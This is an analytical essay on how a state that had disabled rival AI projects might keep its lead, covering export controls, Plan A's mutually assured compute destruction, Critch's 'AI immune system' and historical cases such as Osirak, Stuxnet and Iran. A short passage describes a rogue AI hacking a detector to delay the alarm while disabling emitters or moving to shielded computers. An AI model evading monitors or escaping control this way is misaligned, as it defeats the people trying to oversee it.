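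Keeping a discovery secret isn't force against a rival, even on Lucas's wide definition, because the rival is free to make the discovery itself, so secrecy alone isn't on the five-step scale. Stopping people from revealing the secret is on the scale, because a law that imprisons engineers for taking designs abroad is a standing threat against the leader's own citizens. To hold k near 0.01, the government would have to police many firms and block sales that would make them richer. Davidson thinks one way this could happen is that a small group seizes power and uses obedient AI to run the government and the economy. The leader would still have stood down, since standing down only concerns rivals, but it would be using a lot of coercion at home.

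Export controls are harder to classify. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, and Anthropic argues that tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. The effect of that lead depends on how fast output grows. At today's growth rate, a two-year lead means about 6% more output than a rival, but if output doubled every two months, it would mean about 4,000 times as much.

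Refusing to sell, like the export ban discussed earlier, is economic pressure, which has no step on the scale. Penalties for the sellers, however, are a standing threat, and enforcement adds active force. Anthropic reports that American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the computer company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Chips designed to shut down outside approved countries would be automatic denial.

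Some controls also seem more coercive towards the buyer than others. Anthropic wants to close gaps in the rules on servicing chipmaking machines as well as on selling them. Refusing to repair a machine is closer to coercion than refusing to sell one, because the customer paid for the machine expecting to use it. Anthropic also hopes that a large lead would give the United States leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. Offering to relax the controls in return for concessions would resemble Nozick's communicated threat, as the conditional export ban does. Whether it was a threat or an offer would depend partly on whether China had any claim to the chips.

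Rivals that expected to become irrelevant might attack while they still could, so the leader would also need a defence. Interceptors that shoot down missiles without waiting for orders are a form of automatic denial, though they deny only an attack. A promise to retaliate is a standing threat, so it would technically break a pledge to threaten nobody, but most people would see a great difference between threatening rivals to deter an attack and threatening them to stop them building AI. In space, the leader's threats would be more like the latter, because it would be forbidding others to use resources that nobody had owned before.

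Even if the leader did all of this mildly and succeeded, it would still have reserve power. Everyone would know that a country with 99% of the world's industry could use some of it to make weapons. The leader couldn't give up that power without giving up its advantage.

Nuclear weapons limit what this wealth could achieve. One critic pointed out to Davidson that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, but the United States can't dominate either country because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he had overlooked this, but replied that such a rich country would probably find a way to remove its rivals' ability to strike back. It might build defences that could stop every missile, which would be automatic denial, or destroy the missiles on the ground, which would count as disabling its rivals.

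## A settlement that rivals come to accept

A rich leader would have less need to disarm its rivals if they didn't want to overturn its order. Its lead would then rest on their consent. *After Victory* (2001), by the political scientist G. John Ikenberry, gives the best-known account of how a victor can win that consent. It compares the postwar settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945.

### Why a victor might tie its own hands

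In Ikenberry's account, a state that has just won a major war can dominate the others, withdraw, or try to build a lasting order. The last option requires it to limit its own power, which it does by setting up alliances, councils and trade rules that bind it along with everyone else, and by giving weaker states a regular say in what it does. Those states gain some protection against being bullied or abandoned. The victor gives up some of what it could have taken, but it doesn't have to do as much to make others obey, and the rules it wrote while it was strong may still favour it after it has weakened.

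Suppose a defeated rival has a 30% chance of succeeding if it revolts. Success would be worth 60 to it, and it loses 5 by trying, so revolting is worth 13 on average. It should revolt if an unrestrained leader would leave it with 10, but not if the rules guarantee it 20, even though the leader is just as strong in both cases. The rival also has to believe the guarantee. It will still revolt if it thinks the leader is more than 70% likely to break the rules and leave it with 10.

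Ikenberry's strongest example is the settlement after 1945. The United States helped set up the United Nations, NATO and a system of trade and monetary rules, and its allies mostly tried to keep it involved in Europe instead of combining against it. Germany and Japan came to support the order too, though at first under occupation. It is hard to say how much the institutions contributed to this acceptance, because the allies also feared the Soviet Union and might have accepted a much less restrained leader. The institutions also did not always restrain the United States, which invaded Iraq in 2003 without the Security Council's approval.

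The leader in the seven-day scenario has less reason to restrain itself than the victors of 1945 had. Those victors needed other countries' soldiers, bases and markets, but a leader with advanced AI and robots might need very little from anyone. In Ikenberry's account, the victor also expects its power to decline. A leader whose rivals will recover within a few years should therefore be glad to give up some power now in exchange for rules that favour it later, but a leader that expects its lead to grow every year has much less reason to do so.

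### Whether other states put up with one great power

Since the end of the Cold War, political scientists have argued about how long a world with a single great power can last. Christopher Layne predicted in 1993 that new great powers would rise to balance the United States between 2000 and 2010, as others had risen against France under Louis XIV and against Britain in the nineteenth century. Kenneth Waltz, writing in 2000, considered a world with one great power the least durable international arrangement. He expected the dominant state to take on too many tasks abroad. He also expected weaker states to worry about its power however well it behaved, since nothing would stop it from behaving worse later.

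William Wohlforth argued in 1999 that the American lead was too large for other states to balance against it soon. He reasoned that states balance against a leader when they can hope to match it, and no likely coalition could match the United States. The other major powers were also each other's neighbours, so any that armed itself would alarm the countries next door before it threatened the United States across an ocean.

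In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Nuno Monteiro argues that whether a leading state stays ahead depends partly on what it does. A rising state with nuclear weapons can survive without matching the leader's armed forces. If the leader also lets it grow richer, it has little to gain from an expensive military challenge, so the leader's superiority can last. But the rising state has more reason to arm if the leader tries to hold back its growth. Monteiro didn't expect such a world to be peaceful, because the leader could still end up fighting smaller states without nuclear weapons.

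No state had become the military equal of the United States by 2010, so Layne was wrong about the date. China's rise since then suggests he may have been right that the American military lead would shrink.

Wohlforth's argument seems to apply even better to a leader with a larger lead, but AI might also make balancing easier. A rival wouldn't have to match the leader's fleets and bases if one rebuilt AI project could overturn the balance. Monteiro's argument is weaker here because it depends on rivals feeling safe. In the scenario, the leader has just wrecked their most promising industry and may soon be able to find and destroy their missiles. To get Monteiro's kind of stability, the leader would have to leave the missiles alone and let the rivals' AI industries grow.

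### Doing it through many institutions

Rivals might have less reason to resist an order that no single actor imposed. Critch argued for this in two posts in 2022. In the first, he described what happens when an AI laboratory merely intends to shut down all the others by force. The other laboratories hear about it, partly from staff who leave, and fear for their property and even their safety, since an attack on their hardware could accidentally hurt people. They then have more reason to hurry and take risks to finish first. The laboratory also has to hire people willing to attack outsiders, and these people may start to distrust each other as the team grows. If they build something powerful, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them.

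Critch does want humanity to have ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as when an AI escapes onto the internet or a country develops AI recklessly, but he doesn't want AI developers to plan them. He suggests that a company show the surprising abilities of its early systems to neutral, influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. One reader replied that people who expect the United Nations to listen generally don't favour pivotal acts anyway. Supporters of pivotal acts expect persuasion to fail, and Critch's argument gives them little reason to expect it to work.

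In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch illustrates his alternative with an "AI immune system". The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would become far more secure, and a network of non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse emitters would physically shut down any equipment that appeared to be running rogue AI. Critch would call this a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each did part of the work, with some designing the emitters and others installing them in their own territory. He thinks a process is safer because the world changes piece by piece, and easier because it doesn't constantly alarm people. He doesn't claim that a process will succeed, and he leaves open whether this system would be enough to make humanity safe.

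Yudkowsky replied by asking about the "world global dictatorship" that would run the emitters, and how it would monitor every computer. He also asked what violence Critch had in mind against countries that refused monitoring, and whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan. He said he had talked about burning all GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are, and that Critch's proposal might sound less frightening only because it was vague.

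Other readers raised practical problems. A detector of rogue AI would have to process a lot of information from unsafe systems, so it would be hard to protect from hackers. An AI that hacked the detector could delay the alarm until it had disabled some emitters or moved to shielded computers. If the suspicious machines were in Russia or China, a system based in the United States would have to attack another country, perhaps because of a false alarm.

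Critch makes a good case that planning to act alone does harm before anyone acts. Dividing the work should also reduce resistance, since people may accept measures from their own government that they would fight if a foreign laboratory imposed them. But Yudkowsky is right that the plan would still require force. Each government would have to monitor computers and destroy some of them, and the participants would need a way to deal with any capable country that stayed out. His questions don't show that this requires a world dictatorship, because separate governments could enforce the same rules at home, as they do with many treaties. If every country joined, the system might need very little force between states. Either way, Critch's process would leave nobody dominant, so it is a better model for a lasting order than for one party's lasting lead.

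### Offers from the side that is ahead

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed that the United States and its democratic allies build an AI lead of perhaps two years. Once it was clear that they would win, they would offer China and other adversaries a share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to interfere in their affairs. In return, the adversaries would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. His model was the nuclear non-proliferation regime, which offered countries help with peaceful uses of nuclear technology.

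The coalition would enforce this deal against everyone else. Aschenbrenner didn't specify what would happen to a state that refused, but he wrote that American military power ultimately backed the nuclear regime, and he thought superintelligence would probably allow its owner to destroy an adversary's nuclear forces. Rivals would negotiate because they knew they couldn't win. The arrangement combines reserve power with benefits, and it would become a standing threat once the coalition announced a penalty for cheating. Nothing in the offer would hold the coalition to its promise not to interfere.

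Aschenbrenner expected any treaty between close competitors to fail. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building some more would have changed little. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a state could gain that lead by secretly resuming work.

Later proposals try to solve that problem without waiting for a winner. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on rivals to sabotage any state that insists on racing. To keep such attacks from turning into a wider war, they recommend putting data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside.

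MIRI's proposed treaty would halt the development of superintelligence until it could proceed safely. Members would find and monitor AI chips and try to keep AI infrastructure away from countries that hadn't joined. Member countries could have chips to run existing models, while a country outside the agreement would either get no chips or risk having members disrupt what it built. The coalition would therefore enforce the rules against both members and outsiders, with methods ranging from refusing trade to active force. Asked about the terms for withdrawing, one of the team said that they had no particular expertise there and little confidence in that part of the draft. Those terms matter because a member whose power has grown may well want to leave.

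### Plan A

The most detailed recent proposal is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that its creators call a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* reported in July 2026 that the plan's aim is to delay superintelligence until 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal between the United States and China.

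Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the plan's text, explains how the deal would work. The two governments would tell the few companies that make AI chips to sell only to licensed customers. They would trace existing chips and move them to data centres that both could inspect. They would then raise a shared ceiling on AI capability, and pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of the best human experts. For roughly the next decade, AI systems at that level would work on making superintelligence safe.

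Other countries would get data centres, access to the AI and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules. Astral Codex Ten says this offer isn't strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI on its own. A country that refused would presumably get no new chips.

The United States and China would enforce the deal against each other through what the plan calls mutually assured compute destruction. Tom Davidson explains in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running. China's data centres would be in Canada, and its chips would need messages from the United States. If either side cheated, the other would stop sending messages and destroy the cheater's data centres.

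The plan needs a threat this severe because it holds back software while computing power keeps growing. Davidson estimates that computing power will grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. On these estimates, an explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

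Davidson's main worry is that a government would not carry out the threat. If China caught the United States cheating, it could sacrifice its own data centres to destroy the American ones, or it could keep them and race. Under the plan, the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China 20%. Each would also store some chips out of the other's reach, in proportion to what it owned before the deal. If both sides' data centres were destroyed, China's computing power would fall from more than half of the American total to a tenth. The two sides would also have to destroy chip factories and robots to prevent quick rebuilding, and by then these could make up most of the physical economy.

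As one fix, Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb data centres when they detect a violation, without asking a human. An automatic response would make the threat easier to believe, but nobody could call off the attack if the detector was wrong.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, points out that a government might also trigger the destruction for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might do so if its economy depended less on chips than America's. Radar can detect nuclear missiles in flight, but governments would have to rely on experts to judge whether an AI project was dangerous, and those experts might disagree.

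The essay's main objection is that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to ban. When a Chinese company in the scenario finds a way for AI to learn on the job, American regulators want to stop it and Chinese regulators don't. The two countries' leaders then bargain, threaten and yell at each other until China gives in. Kokotajlo, replying for the AI Futures Project, said he would welcome a better procedure, but that openness and mutual vulnerability would still improve on the present situation. He may be right, but they fall short of Ikenberry's settlement, in which weaker states accept the leader's order partly because they have a predictable say in it. A rival that can wreck the leader's economy also has influence, but it can use that influence only once and would suffer ruinous harm by doing so.

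The commitment problem also remains. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification can't give either state a reason to stay in the agreement as technology, leaders and relative power change. Astral Codex Ten also expects an agreement that drags on to break down, citing the New START treaty between the United States and Russia, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. Plan A is therefore meant to last long enough for researchers to make AI safe, after which trusted AI systems would take over the most dangerous decisions, including control of nuclear weapons. Kokotajlo's team gives something like Plan A only a 5–20% chance of happening.

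The deal is also meant for competitors who are fairly close. The critical essay estimates that American AI models are about eight months ahead of Chinese ones, and notes that China leads in batteries, robots and much other manufacturing. Kokotajlo agrees that China would have less reason to sign if it expected to catch up, though the United States would then have more reason to. In the seven-day scenario, the rivals would have strong reasons to want a deal, but it is less clear why the leader would want one.

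### Making restraint believable

On the eighth day, the leader could offer generous rules and intend to keep them, but its rivals would still wonder what it might do in year 5. To reassure them, it would have to make cheating harder for itself, which means giving up some of its advantage.

The leader would give up a lot by sharing control of computing power. Under Plan A, the American share of the world's computing power would fall from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* reports a forecast that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leading laboratory. Software would eventually let either the United States or China halt the chips at any time, so the leader couldn't use even its remaining share against China's wishes.

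The leader would also have to stop outgrowing everyone else. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the American economy would grow ninefold relative to China's in ten years. Plan A therefore puts AI-run industry in monitored zones and limits the production of robots and computing power to fourfold growth a year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the plan, quotes an American cap of 80 million robots for 2032. The reviewer expects these limits to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate.

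Some of this loss would be permanent. If both sides destroyed their new data centres, the United States would regain its ten-to-one lead over China in computing power. But China would have learned the published methods for building advanced AI, and probably how to make the best chips. Davidson fears China could then win the race because of its stronger industry.

If the leader let rivals inspect its AI, it would reveal its secrets to them. Kokotajlo says in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026) that companies should publish almost everything about how they train their systems, including the exact values they put into them. Inspectors could then check, for example, whether the leader had built its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, the safeguard that Delaney suggested. But a rival that learned how the AI worked would also know much of what it needed to build its own.

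Inspection has gaps even when both sides cooperate. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) describes workable ways to check some agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed regulation of mobile AI devices in areas such as weapons. A rival that had just lost a war would be especially anxious about those devices. Friedman adds that each side has to trust the inspectors, the monitoring equipment and the other side's original count of its chips, and also that the other side won't use inspections to spy.

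The Plan A team, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, estimates that China could probably divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power before the deal without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. A leader with much better AI than its inspectors might hide more. The problem would get worse if dangerous AI came to need less hardware. A participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario asks what would happen if both governments knew how to run superintelligence in secret. The deal would then last only if each government feared its own AI enough to leave it switched off, even though the other could be secretly running one.

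Giving rivals the means to retaliate would reassure them without requiring them to trust inspectors' reports. The simplest way would be to leave their nuclear missiles alone and not build a defence that could stop them all. The leader would give up little wealth or technology, but using force against a rival that rebuilt its AI would become much more dangerous. Missiles are also a poor response to minor cheating, since few governments would start a nuclear war over one unlicensed data centre. Hostage data centres would allow a more proportionate response because a rival can destroy them without killing many people.

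A leader with overwhelming power might be able to take its hostages back. Davidson imagines a cheating state that secretly disables the shutdown mechanism, copies its AI elsewhere, and flies in troops to defend its data centres. He suggests keeping its armed forces out of the host country and the surrounding area. But a leader that had disabled every rival project in a week might find a way around such a rule. To convince its rivals, it would have to give up enough power that they could seriously hurt it, and it might then no longer have a decisive strategic advantage. If it kept enough power to cancel the settlement whenever it liked, the peace would rest on reserve power even if its rivals had signed the agreement.

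A leading country might still accept these disadvantages out of self-interest. Kokotajlo compares Plan A to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in which the leading power also restrained itself to get a deal. He thinks a country leading in AI has stronger reasons to do so, because its AI might turn on it, while its nuclear weapons are very unlikely to. Superintelligence would also be very useful to a president trying to become a dictator at home, while nuclear weapons are hard to use for that. Voters who feared either outcome would have their own reasons to want foreign inspectors in the data centres, and a rival might find those reasons easier to believe than a promise made for its benefit.

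## How fast disabled rivals recover

How much a leader needs a settlement with its disabled rivals depends partly on how soon they could recover and challenge it. If they recover within two years, the leader has to use force again or make a deal quickly. With twenty years, it may be able to stand down and still finish whatever it wanted the time to do.

Nobody has disabled a rival's AI projects on the scale of the seven-day scenario. The closest evidence comes from weapons programmes that stronger states monopolised, dismantled or bombed.

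| Case | What the stronger side held or disabled | Coercion afterwards | Recovery | Likely reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | Sole possession of the bomb | Reserve power only | 4 years to the first Soviet bomb | Published science, spies, Stalin's determination |
| Germany after 1919 | Most of the army; all tanks, military aircraft and submarines | Inspections until 1927, occupation of the Rhineland until 1930 | 16 years to open rearmament, 21 to the defeat of France | Officers and industry survived; the victors stopped enforcing the rules |
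| Germany and Japan after 1945 | Armed forces, arms industries and governments | Occupation until 1952 (Japan) and 1955 (West Germany); American bases ever since | About 10 years to new armed forces; no renewed challenge | New governments, trade, fear of the Soviet Union |
| Osirak, 1981 | Iraq's main reactor | Israel's declared readiness to strike again | Iraq never rebuilt the reactor, but was perhaps 1 to 3 years from a bomb by 1991 | Knowledge survived and the motive grew |
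| Iraq, 1991–2003 | Nuclear, chemical, biological and long-range missile programmes | Inspections, sanctions, no-fly zones, air strikes | No nuclear recovery in 12 years | Constant pressure and little money |
| Stuxnet, about 2009–10 | About 1,000 Iranian centrifuges | Sanctions and further sabotage | Within about a year | Iran still had its workshops and most of its machines |
| Iran since June 2025 | The main enrichment plants and much of their supply chain | Surveillance, threats, a second war from February 2026 | No visible repair of the main plants after 16 months | Danger of further attacks; secrecy makes the true position uncertain |

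### A monopoly that nobody enforced

The United States never attacked the Soviet atomic project, so the years after 1945 show how fast a determined rival can catch up when the leader leaves it alone. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American project, had thought it might take twenty years, and in mid-1949 American intelligence still considered 1953 the most likely date. Soviet spies helped, as did the American proof that a bomb was possible and the official account the United States published of how it had organised the work. The next American lead was shorter, with the United States testing a full hydrogen bomb in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1955.

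Bostrom describes two ways the United States might have turned its nuclear monopoly into a singleton. It could have threatened to bomb any country that started a nuclear programme, and done so if necessary. Or it could have traded its monopoly for a strong international authority with the only nuclear weapons and the power to stop anyone else from making them.

The Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations in 1946, was a version of the second. An international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activity, from uranium mines to reactors, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Americans would have given up their bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and it expected the Western majority in the United Nations to outvote it. The commitment problem arose again because Stalin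 would have had to stop his own project and trust the Americans to give up their bombs later.

Besides Bertrand Russell, supporters of the first option included the mathematician John von Neumann and several American generals. But the United States had only nine bombs in 1946, thirteen in 1947 and about fifty in 1948, and it didn't know where all the important Soviet sites were. It might not have been able to stop the Soviet project even if President Truman had wanted to try.

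Bostrom's explanation for why no singleton formed is more general. A state that could take over the world may see little value in the extra power, refuse to do certain things whatever the reward, doubt that it would win, be unable to get its own officials to act together, or be unwilling to bear the burdens of a takeover. A government like the scenario's leader would still face these restraints, though very capable AI would reduce its doubts about winning and the burden of trying.

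The Americans at least found out quickly that their nuclear monopoly was over. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy, weather aircraft with special paper filters picked up radioactive traces after the Soviet test, though some senior officials weren't convinced until they saw more evidence. There will probably be no equivalent of those filters for superintelligence, according to the essay. A leader that stood down could therefore lose its lead without knowing it, or wrongly believe it had lost it.

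### Germany twice, and Japan

The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, military aircraft and submarines. Allied inspectors searched factories and destroyed weapons. German officers cheated from early on, partly by training pilots and tank crews at secret schools in the Soviet Union, but in 1933 the army was still roughly the size the treaty allowed. By then the inspectors had been gone for six years and French troops had left the Rhineland. Hitler announced conscription in March 1935 and sent soldiers into the Rhineland a year later, and France and Britain chose not to stop him, though they probably could have.

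Germany took 21 years to go from the treaty to the defeat of France, but for most of that time no German government was making an all-out effort to rearm. Once one did, it took only seven years. The 21-year figure is a poor guide to how much time a leader could count on, because it includes the years before Germany decided to try. In the seven-day scenario, several governments would probably decide to try within the week.

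The victors of 1945 destroyed much more, and they also replaced the governments that had fought them. American officials drafted a constitution for Japan that renounced war. Within about ten years, Japan and West Germany had new armed forces, which the United States had encouraged because it wanted help against the Soviet Union. Japan now has the engineers and the plutonium to make nuclear weapons but has chosen not to. Both countries became able to fight again, but they were no longer interested in overturning the international order.

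The binding institutions Ikenberry describes may have helped, alongside occupation and American aid. But American troops have stayed in Japan for eighty years, so it isn't a clear example of a lead that outlasted coercion. Still, few people think those troops are what stops Japan from attacking the United States.

A leader that stood down on the eighth day would be more like the victors of 1919. It would have destroyed its rivals' equipment but left their governments in charge, and unlike those victors, it would have no inspectors.

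### A raid, a computer worm and twelve years of inspections

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that Iraq had bought from France. Israel's prime minister then made a standing threat to do the same to any enemy that tried to build weapons of mass destruction. *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), a study of Iraqi sources by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, concluded that the raid had backfired. Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting towards the ability to make a bomb but had not firmly decided to build one. Afterwards, Saddam Hussein committed far more money and people to a secret weapons programme based on enriched uranium, which didn't require a large, conspicuous reactor. The inspectors who visited Iraq's declared sites in the 1980s missed most of the programme.

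Iraq's new nuclear programme after the 1981 raid on its reactor is the best historical support for the claim that an attack strengthens the victim's motive, but it isn't conclusive. Iraq was also at war with Iran for most of the decade, which gave Saddam another reason to want a bomb, and defenders of the raid argue that a working reactor might have given him one sooner. Iraq still had no bomb ten years after the raid. An attacker that only wanted to buy time could call that a success, though it couldn't have known in 1981 that a war in 1991 would interrupt the new programme.

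After that war, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its long-range missiles. Inspectors found and destroyed most of what remained. Sanctions cut the government's income, and the United States and Britain patrolled large parts of the country by air and bombed it for four days in December 1998, just after the inspectors left. In 2004, the American-led Iraq Survey Group reported that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991 and that Iraq's ability to restart it had declined ever since. Saddam still hoped to recover some of these abilities once sanctions ended.

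So coercion held Iraq back for twelve years, including four without inspectors. But it was expensive for the coalition and terrible for ordinary Iraqis, and it didn't prevent another war. The United States and its allies invaded in 2003 largely because they believed Iraq had kept or restarted programmes it had abandoned.

Stuxnet is the case whose method most resembles the seven-day attack. It was a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while the operators saw normal readings. It probably ruined about 1,000 of some 9,000 machines. Iran replaced them within about a year and had around 19,000 by late 2013. Security researchers also analyzed the worm and published how it worked, so Iran learned a good deal about defending itself. The leader in the scenario did far more damage, but its rivals might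 also learn from the first week of attacks, which would make a second week harder.

### Iran since June 2025

Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities much more heavily during a twelve-day war in June 2025. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing the damage to the nuclear programme* lists the damage to each step of making a bomb. The attacks probably wrecked many of the roughly 18,000 centrifuges then running at Natanz and Fordow. They also destroyed the country's only plant for turning uranium into the gas that centrifuges use. Israel killed an estimated 11 to 20 nuclear scientists.

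Much of Iran's nuclear program survived the bombing. Nearly 4,000 centrifuges weren't running at the time, which made them less vulnerable to the blasts, and Iran has probably trained many other scientists. Most of its 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium seems to be buried under the bombed site at Isfahan. With further enrichment, that would be enough for nine or ten bombs.

Euronews' *تقرير إسرائيلي* (2026) describes a *New York Times* analysis of satellite images covering about twenty of the Iranian sites hit in 2025. By February 2026, there was construction at more than half of them. Iran had chosen to repair many of its missile sites first and had done little at the main nuclear ones. It was also moving equipment to places that are harder to bomb. Hindustan Times' *Iran nuclear program* cites an Israeli research centre's finding that Iran had sealed tunnel entrances at Isfahan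 and was speeding up work on deep sites near Natanz.

A second war began on 28 February 2026, and the attackers hit Iran's nuclear facilities again. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war* reported that CNN had found repair work at two sites, Parchin and Pickaxe Mountain, but none at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz. On 27 October, Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), told the Security Council that the agency had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair any facility damaged in either war, according to Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes*. The two accounts don't quite agree, perhaps because they cover different sites.

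Iran may have recovered more than sixteen months without visible rebuilding suggest, because satellites can't see underground and the IAEA's inspectors haven't been allowed back into any of the bombed facilities. Iran declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and the inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing started that day. Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in mid-November the agency still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the agency also can't rule out that Iran has diverted uranium to other uses.

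In August, experts cited in the Israeli news report *חמשת חודשי המלחמה לא עצרו את הגרעין האיראני* (ynet, 2026) estimated that Iran could still produce a bomb in less than a year. This is compatible with what Grossi said, because Iran would need years to rebuild an industry with 18,000 centrifuges but wouldn't need that industry to make a few bombs from uranium it had already enriched. How long a rival takes to recover depends on whether the attacker destroyed what it had already produced or only its means of producing more.

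Coercion has also continued throughout. American intelligence agencies watch the Isfahan site and say they could detect and respond to any attempt to dig the uranium out. Iran has told the IAEA that it can't discuss monitoring while it faces military threats, according to Newsday's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). The threats may be discouraging Iran from rebuilding, but they also give it a reason, or an excuse, to keep out inspectors who could confirm that it isn't. The attacks seem to have strengthened those who want a bomb, as happened after Osirak, and by March 2026 Iranian hardliners were openly calling for one. We can't tell from this how long the damage would last if the United States and Israel stood down.

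### How far the cases carry over

Rivals recovered when the stronger side left them alone or stopped enforcing its rules. Iraq didn't recover while it was under heavy, continuous pressure, and Germany and Japan recovered as allies. These cases mostly support the view that an advantage needs either continued force or a settlement to last. But there are only seven cases, and four of them involve Iraq or Iran, which learned from each other's experience.

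These cases are also famous, often because something went wrong. Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and as far as anyone knows, Syria never rebuilt it. Historians write much less about that raid than about Osirak. It may show that a single attack can be enough to stop a weak country with little expertise of its own from rebuilding, although a civil war soon occupied the Syrian government. States with large AI industries are more like Germany than Syria in strength and expertise.

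A more important limit for the AI arguments is that in none of these cases did the leader's technology speed up its own further progress. The United States kept improving its bombs after 1945, but the bombs didn't help to design better ones. If AI does help to build better AI, a rival that takes four years to recover may find the leader much further ahead than the Americans were in 1949, as in the growth model with diffusion. The historical cases can suggest how long a rival takes to get back to where it was, but they are little help in judging whether that would be enough to end the leader's advantage.

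### Copies that survive

Like Iran's enriched uranium, a trained AI model takes a large industrial effort to produce and remains useful after somebody destroys the facilities that made it. Barnett notes in the MIRI paper *The Closing Window* (2026) that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, but running it takes only a few. A model is also much easier to hide than uranium, because the largest ones anyone can download take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett thinks it could be impossible to prove to other states that every copy of a model is gone, even if it is.

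If the leader in the scenario missed one backup, a rival that still had a few suitable chips could be using its old system again within days. Rivals could also turn to "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. To stop that, the leader would have to erase copies from a very large number of private computers.

How useful those copies would be depends on how far they trail the best private models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had been four months behind since January. On the index it used, which combines many tests, the average difference was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the gap had widened slightly from about three months in October 2025.

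Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has separately measured how far open models trail private ones at cyberattacks, which the leader relied on to win. It gave models 70 short hacking tasks and had them attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the best open model, the Chinese GLM-5.2, did about as well on the short tasks as a leading private model released four months earlier. On the long attacks, it matched one released seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

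It isn't clear that the gap is still closing. An October 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open model six to seven months behind on cyber tasks. AISI warned that its result didn't show whether open models would match the large jumps that two private models made in April. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for cyber work when it came out, but judged it significantly weaker than the strongest private American models. Some comparisons on private tests, which developers can't prepare for, suggest that public tests understate the general gap by almost half.

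These figures describe how closely followers trail in normal times, when they have large numbers of chips, read the leader's published research and can train on its models' answers. After the seven days, they would have lost nearly all the chips and perhaps access to the research and models too. A gap of four months therefore means that on the eighth day, rivals could probably still get a system that was nearly up to date before the attack. It doesn't mean that they would recover in four months.

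Disabled rivals might not need specialised chips to run an old model. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a single gaming computer matched the best private models from a year or less earlier. But to build a better model, a rival would need to train again.

### Rebuilding with a thousandth of the chips

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power, or "compute". This improvement in efficiency lets a rival recover even if it never gets another chip. Let s be the fraction of its compute that survives, and let g be the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Suppose that the rival was using all its compute before the attack. It gets its old capability back after t years, when

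g^t = 1/s, so t = ln(1/s)/ln(g).

If a thousandth of the compute survives and g is 3, then t is 6.91/1.10, or about 6.3 years. If g is 6, t is about 3.9 years.

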